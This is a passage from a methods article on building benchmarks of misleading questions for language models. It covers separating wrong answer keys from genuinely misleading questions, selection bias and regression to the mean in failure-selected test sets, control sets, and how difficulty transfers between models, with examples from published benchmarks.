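These checks work on ordinary benchmarks because strong models seldom agree on a wrong answer there, but they often do on misleading questions. In the changed ant puzzle, where every ant walks clockwise, GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, while the key was 0. Their answers would have looked the same if the question had been the original puzzle with 0 mistakenly recorded as the key. Checking whether wrong answers concentrate on one option can reveal guessing, but it can't distinguish a misleading question from one with a wrong key.

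So the published precision figures do not apply to a test of misleading questions. In the opening example, flagging every question where the samples agree on an answer other than the key would catch nearly all of the 44 selected questions. Only 15 of them have wrong keys, so the precision would be about 35%. Deleting every flagged question would remove the broken questions but also almost all of the misleading ones.

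Comparing a weak model with a strong one fails in the same way. On Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' changed puzzles, the small Qwen 2.5 7B got 49.7% right and GPT-4o got 29.5%. Of the 149 puzzles, the small model therefore solved at least 30 that GPT-4o did not. Some of those may have been unclear, but a model that has memorised the original puzzle more thoroughly could also be easier to mislead. Discarding every such puzzle for having a bad key would remove some of the best questions in the set.

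The methods that use many models have a related weakness. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between sound questions can be negative if the questions need different skills, and resisting a tempting wrong answer may well be a different skill from knowing the facts. It is also safer to measure the models' ability on ordinary questions from the pool than on the selected questions, since a third of the selected questions' answer keys could be wrong.

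Correlations and curves can't assess a question that all the models answer the same way. Land and Bikel left out 1,685 such questions before fitting. Every model got most of these right. They analysed the rest separately because unanimous disagreement with the key is a reason to suspect the question. On a test of misleading questions, it could equally mean that the question misled every model.

Their 95% also may not carry over to this setting, because the labels came from GPT-5.4 and other strong models, and a question that misleads strong models might also mislead these judges into calling a correct key wrong. This probably matters little on the benchmarks they studied, but it would matter a lot on a set like SaliTrap, which often misleads even the best models.

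The automatic signs are still useful for deciding which questions to read first, but telling misleading questions from broken ones requires evidence that doesn't depend on the selection model's answers.

### Checking the key independently

The best evidence that a question is misleading rather than broken is an answer key that someone can derive without asking a language model. A short program can go through the possible outcomes of the ant puzzle or solve "24 = 3p". If the program confirms the key, the remaining risk is that the question's wording describes a different problem from the one the program solves.

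Factual questions need a source, and somebody has to read it carefully. Another question in Humanity's Last Exam asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. Its author gave the answer as one hour and cited a pharmaceutical standard. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the same standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applied only to vials and that an ampoule has to be used immediately, so the question's author had probably misread it.

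A second option is to have other solvers answer the question without seeing the answer key. Reflection AI asked several independent solvers to derive each answer again and accepted the question only if they agreed. This is sensible for training data, where losing a good question does little harm. In a test made of misleading questions, the solvers may share the selection model's weakness, and the rule would then remove many of the questions the developer wants.

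It helps to give the solver something the selection model lacked, such as a search engine, a program or a warning about the suspected kind of trap. On SaliTrap, for example, an instruction to check for physical impossibility helped models. If a warned model changes its answer to match an answer key it has not seen, the question is probably sound. If it keeps its original answer and gives a good reason, a person should review the question. The warning must be general, because a specific one would give the answer away.

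### What people can add

People make good independent solvers because a misleading question should be easier for them than for the model. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, built a measure called AdvScore on this idea. They collected answers from people and from ten models to the same questions, and fitted item response theory to all of them together. For each question, they then took the probability that a skilled person answers correctly and subtracted the same probability for a skilled model, where "skilled" means above average within the group. If $\mu$ is this difference, the score is

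$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + \kappa)$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, and $\kappa$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the question separates strong test takers from weak ones.

A question with a wrong answer key usually gets a score near zero, since people and models both fail it. $\delta$ is supposed to lower the score of an ambiguous question, such as the paper's example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. But $\delta$ is the average deviation of a set of probabilities, so it can't exceed 0.5, and even complete disagreement among the best people removes only a third of the score. A developer who wants to exclude ambiguous questions should look at $\delta$ separately.

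The measure's results vary considerably between test sets. On AdvQA, which Sung and colleagues created using the score, skilled people had an advantage of 0.17 over skilled models, and the AdvScore was 0.31. On Bamboogle, an older set meant to be hard for models, the advantage was −0.12, so the models did better than the people. Collecting the evidence takes some effort, as AdvQA alone needed 1,839 answers from 172 people.

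AdvScore can also give a high score to a question with a wrong answer key. If the key records a popular misconception, many people will match it and a well-informed model will not, so the question will look misleading rather than broken. On specialist questions, ordinary people may also have no advantage over the model. In *ARCH-B*, Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) asked people without architectural training to match photographs, floor plans and other drawings of the same building. They got 35% right on four-option questions, while the best model got 84%. Because these people were close to guessing, their wrong answers provide very little evidence about whether the key is correct.

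Reviewers need time and some expertise to judge such questions. Parikh and García del Castillo y López generated 2,200 candidates, tested four models on them and reviewed the 1,013 that at most two of the models answered correctly. Two researchers had to agree that each question had a single correct answer and that a person could solve it. The table shows how many of them the final benchmark includes.

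| Models that answered correctly | Reviewed | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 33 | 22% |
| One | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| Two | 610 | 244 | 40% |

The researchers were most likely to drop the questions that every model got wrong, as one would expect if faults are concentrated among them. The share of questions dropped overstates the share that were faulty, though, because the researchers also dropped some to balance the benchmark. They could see how many models had solved each question while they reviewed it, which may have made them more suspicious of the hardest ones. It would have been better to hide these counts, and to mix in some easy questions so that reviewers could not assume that every model had failed.

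Reviewing after selection takes little work. In the opening example, people would read 44 questions instead of 1,000. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong keys and mistakenly rejects 10% of the misleading questions. About three wrong keys and 26 misleading questions remain, so 11% of the test is still broken. A second, equally accurate reviewer would reduce this to about 3% if the two made their mistakes independently. In practice the figure would be higher, because experts often overlook the same faults.

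### The model's answers to the original question

With rewritten questions, the developer can also compare the model's results on the original and the rewrite. If the model gets the original right in every sample and the rewrite wrong in every sample, the original key is almost certainly correct, the grader can parse the model's answers, and the model has the required knowledge. The rewrite must have caused the errors, either through the intended distraction or through a change of meaning that the similarity filter missed. Someone still has to check the new text for a change of meaning, but can ignore the other possible faults.

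Wrong answer keys tend to spread. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question. A search that makes several rewrites of one bad original will spread the error in the same way.

When a rewrite changes a question's answer, a model's success on the original is evidence only for the original answer key, so the new key needs a separate check. Success on the original can still help explain wrong answers to the rewrite. For example, a model that solves the original ant puzzle and then gives 3/4 for the changed one has probably repeated the answer it knew.

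Liang and colleagues began with questions that the target model answered correctly. Huang and colleagues' distraction search doesn't require this. If the model gets an original wrong in all five samples, the search counts it as a success and admits it without adding any distraction. GPT-4o-mini got 11% of the originals wrong, and the search could succeed on about 56% of them, so as many as a fifth of those successes might involve no rewriting. Some of these questions will be too hard for the model, and others will have been broken from the start. Testing the originals first and setting aside the ones that the model always fails would keep both kinds out of the results.

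## Why the selected set's own error rate proves little

Suppose reviewers have removed every broken question from a test and confirmed the remaining answer keys. The developer then reports that the selection model gets almost everything on it wrong. This result is circular, because the developer kept the questions for exactly that reason. The circularity can come about in three ways:

- The developer reports the selection samples themselves as the result.
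- The developer draws fresh samples, but from the selection model, on questions picked for that model's failures.
- One model writes the questions, filters them and judges the answers, so no step exposes a mistake that the model always makes.

Fresh samples fix only the reuse of old answers. To fix the other two problems, the developer must change what it reports or how it chooses and checks the questions.

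### Why the error rate falls on fresh samples

The table shows how many questions of each kind remain on average from a pool of 1,000 if we keep only those the model gets wrong in every selection sample.

| True error rate | In the pool | After one sample | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 700 | 140 | 28 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 81 | 59 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 159 | 66 |
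| Error rate on selection samples | | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Error rate on fresh samples | 33% | 48% | 65% | 86% |

After one selection sample, 330 questions remain, and the model got all of them wrong. On a fresh sample it gets only 159 of them wrong, or 48%. Those 159 are also the questions that would survive a second selection sample. The fresh error rate is therefore the number of questions that would pass one more round, divided by the number that have passed so far. If $e_i$ is the true error rate of question $i$, then after $n$ selection samples it is about

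$$\frac{\sum_i e_i^{\,n+1}}{\sum_i e_i^{\,n}}$$

This rises with $n$ but never exceeds the highest error rate in the pool, which is 0.9 here. So the measured 100% is too high no matter how many selection samples the developer draws.

Statisticians call this kind of fall regression to the mean. Whether a question is selected depends partly on its difficulty and partly on luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next sample. Looser rules have the same problem. If the developer keeps questions with at least four wrong answers out of five, the measured error rate is 90%, but the rate on new samples is 76%.

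For example, reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam saw only questions that several models had failed, yet GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished test and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design" and attribute the correct answers to noise in the models' output. Guessing probably accounts for some of them. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed on those and got everything else wrong could score nearly 5%. Phan and colleagues chose not to filter these questions out, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

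These scores are much closer to zero than the 52% a model gets in the example pool after selection with a single sample. Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam must have had error rates close to 1 for these models, either because they were very hard or because their answer keys were wrong.

Choosing the best model on a leaderboard has the same effect as choosing the hardest questions. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top-ranked score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points before a statistical correction and 0.73 after it. These errors are much smaller than the 14-point fall in the example because a leaderboard score averages over many tasks, while each question here is selected or rejected based on five answers.

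### Fresh samples and held-back samples

A developer who still has access to the selection model can ask it the selected questions again. For the 66 questions in the example, the developer can estimate the average error rate to within about eight percentage points with one new answer per question, and to within about 3.5 with five.

If the model is no longer available, the developer has to work with the old samples. In *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026), Shah and Li studied a system in which a judge with some randomness scores several candidate answers and the highest-scoring one is returned. A search that keeps the most misleading of several rewrites works in much the same way. Shah and Li proved that the winner's true score can be estimated without bias if the selection uses fewer scores per candidate than the developer has collected, but not if it uses all of them.

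Under the all-wrong rule, for example, a question with error rate $e$ fails all five selection samples and then a sixth, fresh one with probability $e^6$. The average of any calculation based on five right-or-wrong answers contains no power of $e$ above the fifth, so it can't equal $e^6$ for every error rate. Shah and Li's proof is a version of this argument.

The solution is to hold some samples back. With three samples per question, the developer can select questions using two samples, measure the error rate on the third, repeat with each sample held back in turn, and average the three results. This average estimates the error rate for a slightly weaker selection rule, though, because each selection uses one fewer sample. In the example pool, holding back one of the five samples gives an error rate of about 83%, which is right for questions selected on four samples but too low for questions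 selected on five.

Shah and Li tested the method on artificial scores for eight candidates with true averages between 0.2 and 0.8. They selected using one score per candidate.

| Scores per candidate | Typical error when reusing the selection score | Typical error with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.845 | 0.240 |
| 8 | 0.831 | 0.138 |

Doubling the number of scores barely helped when the selection score was reused, because most of the error was bias. Another method scores every candidate once, then draws extra scores only for the selected one. With three extra scores, this takes 11 scores instead of 32. Its typical error was 0.379, but it was more precise for the same total number of scores. A developer who pays for each answer should therefore draw fresh samples for the selected questions and use rotation only when that isn't possible.

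Removing all bias can also make an estimate noisier. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the selection uses all but one of $K$ scores. The worst-case squared error of the best unbiased estimate then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so collecting four times as many scores halves it. If some bias is acceptable, the best estimate's worst-case squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and the same increase cuts it to a quarter. A developer with many samples may therefore do better to accept a small, known bias.

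The method also requires independent samples. When Shah and Li gave each candidate's scores a correlation of 0.4, the estimate came out 0.135 too high. Answers sampled at a temperature near zero or copied from a cache would cause the same problem.

### An accurate figure for the wrong questions

The 86% error rate would describe only the 66 selected questions, even if thousands of fresh samples confirmed it. Across the whole pool, the model gets 33% of questions wrong. The developer could have reported 48% or 65% for the same model by drawing fewer selection samples, so the figure depends heavily on the selection rule.

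The selected set's error rate can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a stronger model has an error rate of 0.02 on 970 questions in the pool and 0.9 on the other 30. It gets about 5% of the pool wrong, compared with 33% for the first model. The same five-sample rule would select about 18 questions for it, and its error rate on new samples of those questions would be 90%. The first model's corresponding rate is 86%, so the stronger model would look slightly worse.

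A reader who knew the size of the pool could still conclude only that the first model gets at least 5.6% of it wrong, which is the 6.6% of questions selected multiplied by 86%. A useful report would include all of these:

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Size of the pool and where it came from | 1,000 questions |
| Selection rule and share kept | Five wrong out of five, 6.6% |
| Error rate on the whole pool | 33% |
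| Error rate on the selected questions, from fresh samples | 86% |
| Error rate on an unselected control set | About 33% |

The developer can estimate the error rate on the whole pool without more sampling, because the model has already answered every question at least once. The fraction of first answers that are wrong is an unbiased estimate, even if the developer stopped sampling the easy questions early.

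The control set is a random sample that the developer sets aside from the pool before selection. It is useful alongside the pool figure because it is small enough for people to review and for others to rerun on later models. With 200 questions, the margin of error in this example is about 6.5 percentage points. Reviewers should apply the same checks to the control set as to the selected questions, so that differences in cleaning aren't mistaken for differences in difficulty.

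Neither figure measures the error rate in ordinary use. If the pool consists of rewrites designed to mislead, even a random sample of it is very different from the questions users ask. To estimate how often a model makes these mistakes in practice, the developer needs a second control set drawn from real use.

### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered questions

TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is an early example of a benchmark with separate results for filtered and unfiltered questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" They asked the largest GPT-3 model each question several times at temperatures above zero and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437 filtered questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the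 model, for a total of 817.

Human raters gave each answer a truth score between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues published each model's average score on all the questions and on the unfiltered ones, which is enough to work out its average on the filtered ones. The table shows the scores out of 100.

| Model | Unfiltered | Filtered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, with the prompt used for filtering | 28 | 14 | 14 |
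| GPT-3 175B, with a prompt that encourages truthful answers | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-3 350M | 38 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-J 6B | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 30 | 29 | 1 |

The gap is largest for the combination of model and prompt used for the filtering. With a different prompt, the same model scored almost as well on the filtered questions as on the others. The smallest GPT-3 model also has a fairly large gap, so the filtered questions may be somewhat harder in general. But most of the 14 points probably come from the selection.

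The filter also affected one of the paper's best-known results, that larger models tend to be less truthful. Over all 817 questions, the truth scores of the four GPT-3 models fall steadily with size, from 33 for the smallest to 21 for the largest. On the unfiltered questions, the largest model scores 28 and the second largest 26, so the score no longer falls between those two. That difference could be chance, and the smallest model is still the most truthful at 38. Lin and colleagues had good evidence for the wider trend, because the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which were not used in the filtering, showed a similar one.

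But the unfiltered questions are an imperfect control set, because Lin and colleagues had just spent a long time learning what misled GPT-3 when they wrote them. They made a better control set for a different purpose by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. The largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models did well on these altered questions, so the form of the original questions did not mislead them. Lin and colleagues also note that their questions don't come from a deployed system, and may make models look more or less truthful than they are in use.

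*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) tested whether models did better on TruthfulQA's published questions than on new, equivalent ones. It covered only the unfiltered part of TruthfulQA, because the GPT-3 model used for the original filtering was no longer available to filter the new questions. Developers who filter with a commercial model should expect to lose access to it, and should save every answer to every candidate question, including the questions they reject.

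### Selecting without the tested model

A developer can avoid testing a model on questions picked for its own failures by leaving it out of the selection. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinExam-10K* with 10,198 multiple-choice questions modelled on two sets of professional finance exams, the CFA and the FRM. They collected one answer per question from each of 17 models, ten through online services and seven that they ran themselves. A question's score is the average of the two groups' success rates on it. Questions scoring at least 2/3 are easy, those scoring 1/3 or less are hard, and the rest are medium.

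With all 17 models, this gives 6,578 easy, 2,183 medium and 1,437 hard questions. Lin, Sun and colleagues recalculated the bands without a model before reporting its results by difficulty. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 97.9% on easy questions, 34.7% on hard ones and 85.3% overall. They kept the easy questions and reported the overall score, so readers don't have to infer performance on the whole pool from the 34.7%.

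Leaving the tested model out of the panel matters less as the panel grows. With a panel of one, the hard band would contain exactly the questions that model got wrong, so it would score zero there. Here, each online model contributes one twentieth of a question's score, so removing one can change the band only for questions near a cut-off. Leaving the tested model out reduces the circularity but may not remove it, because the remaining models may share its weaknesses.

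Selecting questions by error rate also doesn't keep out broken ones. Questions that had lost a table or shared case description needed to answer them made up 25% of the full set but 74% of the hard band. On the 372 hard questions with nothing missing, the best score rose to 54.6%.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two hard tests for models acting as judges, which have to pick the better of two answers. One test contains 245 items selected because at least one of the seven tested judges got them wrong. The other contains 139 items in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made both answers harder to judge, without reference to the judges' errors.

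Some conclusions from the set chosen by errors did not hold on the constructed set. When the worse answer left out an important qualification, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 70.5% to 59.2% on the set chosen by errors, but Sonnet was slightly ahead on the constructed set, at 36.7% to 33.3%. The second comparison used only 30 items, so it doesn't show that Sonnet is better, but it doesn't support the earlier 11-point gap either.

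Selecting by pooled errors may also have exaggerated the differences between strong and weak judges. If one failure by any judge is enough to include an item, most items come from the weakest judges' failures, so those judges score badly on the set. GPT-4o-mini spotted 12.5% of the invented facts in the set chosen by errors, while Sonnet spotted 92.4%, a gap of about 80 points. On the constructed set, they scored 26.9% and 80.8%, a gap of about 54 points. The two sets differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole difference in the gap.

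Researchers can also choose hard questions using a score that doesn't depend on any model's answers. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) used such a score to select the hardest tenth of a set of standard mechanics problems. The resulting 52 problems were too easy for the best models. Of the 13 models that attempted them, four solved all 52 and seven others solved at least 45.

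Yang and Wang then wrote a second group of problems that combined effects textbooks usually treat separately, such as elastic and plastic bending. They fixed the set before giving it to any model. Scores on its 25 ordinary problems ranged from none correct to all correct. They had decided to write harder problems based on how models did on the first group, but they did not select individual problems by whether a model failed them. The scores are therefore free of the selection effect in the example pool, although they describe only this kind of problem.

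The second group also included 30 pairs of problems that served as controls for each other. Each pair had a sound problem and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. A model had to solve the sound one and reject the impossible one. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 sound ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Without the sound versions, Yang and Wang could have mistaken the 10 rejections for a modest ability to spot flaws.

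### One model as writer, filter and judge

Using one model for every step can hide its mistakes from the developer. Suppose a model wrongly treats coughing as a way to stop a heart attack. If it writes a question about this, it records the false answer as the key. If it then answers its own question, its answers match the key and the question drops out as too easy. If the selection samples instead come from a different model that answers correctly, the first model marks those answers wrong, and the broken question enters the test as a misleading one.

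Few projects use one model for every role, but many use the same model for two or three. For example, Huang and colleagues used the same model to write distractions and to answer the questions. In SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 was both a selection model and the judge.

Li and colleagues checked for this problem in their own benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers, scored how subtle the flaws were, and was one of the seven judges tested. It came sixth overall, which they took as a sign that writing the material had given it no systematic advantage. This is weak evidence, because a poor judge could have an advantage and still finish sixth.

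In their second and better check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write flawed answers for part of the benchmark. The judges finished in a similar order on four of the five measurable conditions, but they scored up to 40 points lower on Claude's version, even though the flaws had similar subtlety ratings. The choice of model to write the questions can therefore change the error rate a great deal, even if it hardly affects the ranking. A developer who can't make a second version of the whole test could still have another model write a small part of it, and have people judge a sample of the answers.

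### When circular selection does no harm

A developer who only wants examples of failures, for people to read or models to train on, doesn't need an unbiased error rate. Selecting by repeated failure is an efficient way to find them. The 66 questions in the example contain 59 of the 100 that the model usually gets wrong, so studying them is a much better use of time than reading the whole pool.

The failures can also suggest patterns to test on new questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned 15 older benchmarks and read the mistakes models still made. In one, the model had to say which of two events happened second, and it named the first. They generated more questions in the same format, and three models got over 85% of them wrong.

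Claude 3.5 Sonnet made another mistake on a problem about 4,422 students travelling in buses with six seats each. The division gives exactly 737 buses, but the model added one more, as if there were a remainder. On new problems of this kind with a prime number as the answer, it made the same mistake 20% of the time. Both patterns began with an observed failure, so the original examples did not show that one was about four times as common as the other. Vendrow and colleagues could estimate the rates because they generated new questions without first checking whether the models would fail, but the rates apply only to questions in the chosen format.

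Collecting failures for training is equally reasonable, but regression to the mean can make the training look more effective than it was. If a developer selects questions that a model gets wrong five times out of five, then trains and retests the model, the error rate in the example will fall from 100% to 86% even if the training did nothing. The developer should also draw fresh samples from the untrained model and use their error rate as the baseline. Testing both versions on the unselected control set would also show whether the training made the model worse at ordinary questions.

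## Whether the questions are hard for other models

A developer who has drawn fresh samples and set aside a control set knows how the selection model does on the questions, but other models may do quite differently. If the selection model often gets questions about noble gases wrong, repeated sampling will fill the test with those questions, and a model that doesn't make the same mistakes will do well on it. The developer can check for this by giving the questions to other models, but the raw scores are easy to misread because a weak model gets many questions wrong however they were chosen.

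### The transfer table

A transfer table has one row for each model used to select questions and one column for each model tested on them. Each entry is the column model's error rate, measured on fresh samples, for the questions selected using the row model.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions includes 40 that mislead models A, B and C. Another 60 mislead only A, 60 mislead only B, 60 mislead only C, and the other 780 mislead none. When a question misleads a model, the model gets it wrong 90% of the time. On questions that don't mislead them, A is wrong 10% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Each model's selected set contains the questions it gets wrong five times out of five.

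| Questions selected by | A's error rate | B's error rate | C's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (whole pool) | 18% | 27% | 45% |
| A | 90% | 48% | 60% |
| B | 42% | 90% | 60% |
| C | 38% | 45% | 83% |

On the questions A selected, C gets 60% wrong and B only 48%, so it looks as if A's questions are a bigger problem for C. But C gets 45% of the whole pool wrong anyway. Subtracting each model's error rate on the pool gives the rise that came with the selection:

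| Questions selected by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +72 | +21 | +15 |
| B | +24 | +63 | +15 |
| C | +20 | +18 | +38 |

The rises for B and C are well above zero here because about 24 of the 59 questions A selected mislead every model. If A's questions misled only A, those rises would be close to zero.

Subtraction overcorrects slightly. A's questions mislead B and C equally often, but C's error rate has less room to rise. Dividing each rise by the largest rise possible (73 points for B and 55 for C) gives nearly equal results, 29% for B and 27% for C. This division is worth doing whenever the models' error rates on the pool are far apart.

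Model A is the best of the three models on the pool but the worst on the questions selected by how often it got them wrong, so a leaderboard based on those questions would rank the strongest model last.

### When the selection model comes off worst

In 2021, Phang and colleagues built a nearly full transfer table with 18 language models. They used two existing datasets in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and two existing multiple-choice tests of common sense. For each model, they ran the AFLite filter with weak classifiers that used the model's internal representation of the text. They then tested all 18 models on the questions that remained.

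Filtering with a stronger model generally left questions that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of selection model. Much of this could be noise, since a few answers can move a model several places when every score lies between 35% and 45%. On the two commonsense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

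Phang and colleagues also compared each model's rank on the full dataset with its rank after filtering with the same pretrained model. All but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose. Noise is a poor explanation, since noise alone should have moved some of the middling models up. The tested and filtering versions were trained on the task separately, so their shared weaknesses probably came from pretraining. A new chatbot built on the same base as the selection model could inherit these weaknesses too, though the models in this experiment are tiny by current standards.

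They found a similar pattern in Adversarial NLI, whose later rounds used the model RoBERTa-large to decide which statements counted as errors. On those rounds, most of the models they tested scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-large scored markedly worse. They drew no firm conclusion because they had only two selection models to compare across the human-written datasets.

The distraction search in *Breaking Focus* provides newer evidence that is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini got 18.5% right on the questions it had selected itself and 23.5% on those GPT-4o had selected. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model is "more aware of its weaknesses" than other models are, but the search keeps whatever the model got wrong, which requires no awareness. In each case, the model that selected the questions also wrote the distractions, so the five-point gap combines the effects of writing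 and selection. Separating them would require GPT-4o to write distractions for GPT-4o-mini to select, and vice versa. The gap is also small, and with 400 questions in each set it would be just within the margin of error.

The larger run, with GPT-4o-mini as the only selection model, gives a clearer result. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on the original questions from all four datasets, but lower on the rewritten questions from three of those datasets.

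| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini's lead on originals | Lead on rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | +10.4 | −1.0 |
| OpenbookQA | +9.0 | +1.6 |
| TruthfulQA | +3.7 | −12.3 |
| MMLU | +9.0 | −4.5 |

The one-point deficit on CommonsenseQA could easily be chance, but the reversal on TruthfulQA is too large for that. Most of the reversal probably comes from the selection. When a single prompt added context and nobody selected the results, GPT-4o-mini still led Llama-3.1-8B by 14 points, but it trailed by six on the questions from the search. GPT-4o-mini may also be easier to distract, since it lost 13 points from the unselected context and Llama-3.1-8B lost five.

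In the same run, much of the difficulty carried over to other models. GPT-4o-mini lost the most of the seven models on every dataset, with an average loss of 57 points across the four. The other six lost an average of 43 points, about three quarters as much, which is a rough measure of how much of the difficulty transferred. Their average losses ranged from 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50 for Gemma-2-27B.

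### Why models share mistakes

Huang and colleagues also compared which original questions the search could make misleading for different models. For any pair of models, the search either succeeded for both or failed for both on about 82% of the questions. It succeeded on somewhat more than half of the questions for each model, so two models would agree about 51% of the time if the successes were unrelated. The observed agreement is well above that.

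However, this agreement is only about the original questions. A question about minerals may be easy to make misleading for two models, but each may need a different distraction. The 82% is therefore good evidence for screening the originals once and using the result for several models, as the classifiers did, but weaker evidence that a finished rewrite will mislead a second model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on ordinary questions that both get wrong. Agreement was substantially higher when both models were accurate overall, and when they shared a developer or base architecture. This suggests that a test selected with one strong model should transfer fairly well to other strong models, and best to those with the same developer or base architecture.

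Models from different developers also make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Forecasting inflates this correlation, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and the paper reports that the correlation between their errors is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

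*RankLLM* (2026) looked for questions that are hard for only one family of models. It tested 30 models on 35,550 questions, and a single family accounted for over 90% of the difficulty score on 246 of them (0.69%). None of the 246 was among the 1,000 hardest, but this is nearly guaranteed, since a question scores as very hard only if many models fail it. These questions could still make up much more than 0.69% of a test selected with one model from such a family, because selection would keep many of them and discard most of the other 35,304.

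*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) searched for questions that bring out social bias. Models' rates of biased answers did not differ significantly between questions generated by models from the same family and questions from other families. Grok 4, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose families had no part in generating the questions, behaved much like the other models. A biased answer isn't the same as a wrong one, but this search tuned its questions to particular models and still found general weaknesses.

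### Leaving one model out: OpenTWBench

The most direct way to test for transfer is to repeat the selection without one of the models and then test that model on the selected questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, using four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan, such as local food and the rules for train passengers. They gave 2,665 questions to seven open-weight models and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong.

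For the leave-one-out test, they used six of the models to select questions and tested the seventh on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the six models whose results they published. The last column gives the number of questions that only that model got wrong, which is how many are removed from the 1,696 when that model isn't used to select questions.

| Model | All 2,665 questions | Selected by the other six | Selected by all seven | Missed by this model alone |
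|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2 | 52.9 | 46.9 | 191 |

The models' ranking stayed the same after the selection, except that Gemma-3-27B and Nemotron swapped places over a difference of 0.2 points. The score of Qwen3.8-27B, which was not in the panel, fell about as much as the others, from 72.0% on the full set to 59.0% on the 1,696 selected questions.

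Each model scored lower when it took part in the selection than when it didn't. The drop was 6.0 points for Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.8 for Mistral-Large. At least 29% of the finished test consists of questions that only one model missed.

The rule was also very mild, since it removed only the questions that all seven models got right and kept nearly two thirds of the pool. The leave-one-out test therefore mainly shows that when six models all get a question right, a seventh usually does too. A developer can't learn much from it about a test made only of questions that one model gets wrong five times out of five.

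### Leaving one family out: M-GATE

*M-GATE*, from the language-services company RWS, used a stricter rule. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, and a model had to say whether each sentence contained a grammatical error. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1) misjudged it. Each model answered once, at temperature zero. RWS left flagship models out of the panel to avoid building the test around the weaknesses of the models most likely to score highest on it. After two other linguists had checked each sentence, RWS selected 100 per language, mostly the hardest.

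To check for bias against a family, they rescored every model on only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the four panel models outside that family. They then compared how much the family's scores rose with how much the other models' scores did. A larger rise for the family means that its own panel member had made the test harder for the rest of the family. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance.

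| Family | Panel member | Extra rise for the family |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.014 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.022 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.068 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.069 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.113 |

The shifts for OpenAI and Google are too small to matter, which is reassuring because Google's models are near the top of the ranking. But the other three families were clearly at a disadvantage. For a model that flags about half of the sentences, 0.113 is roughly six percentage points of accuracy.

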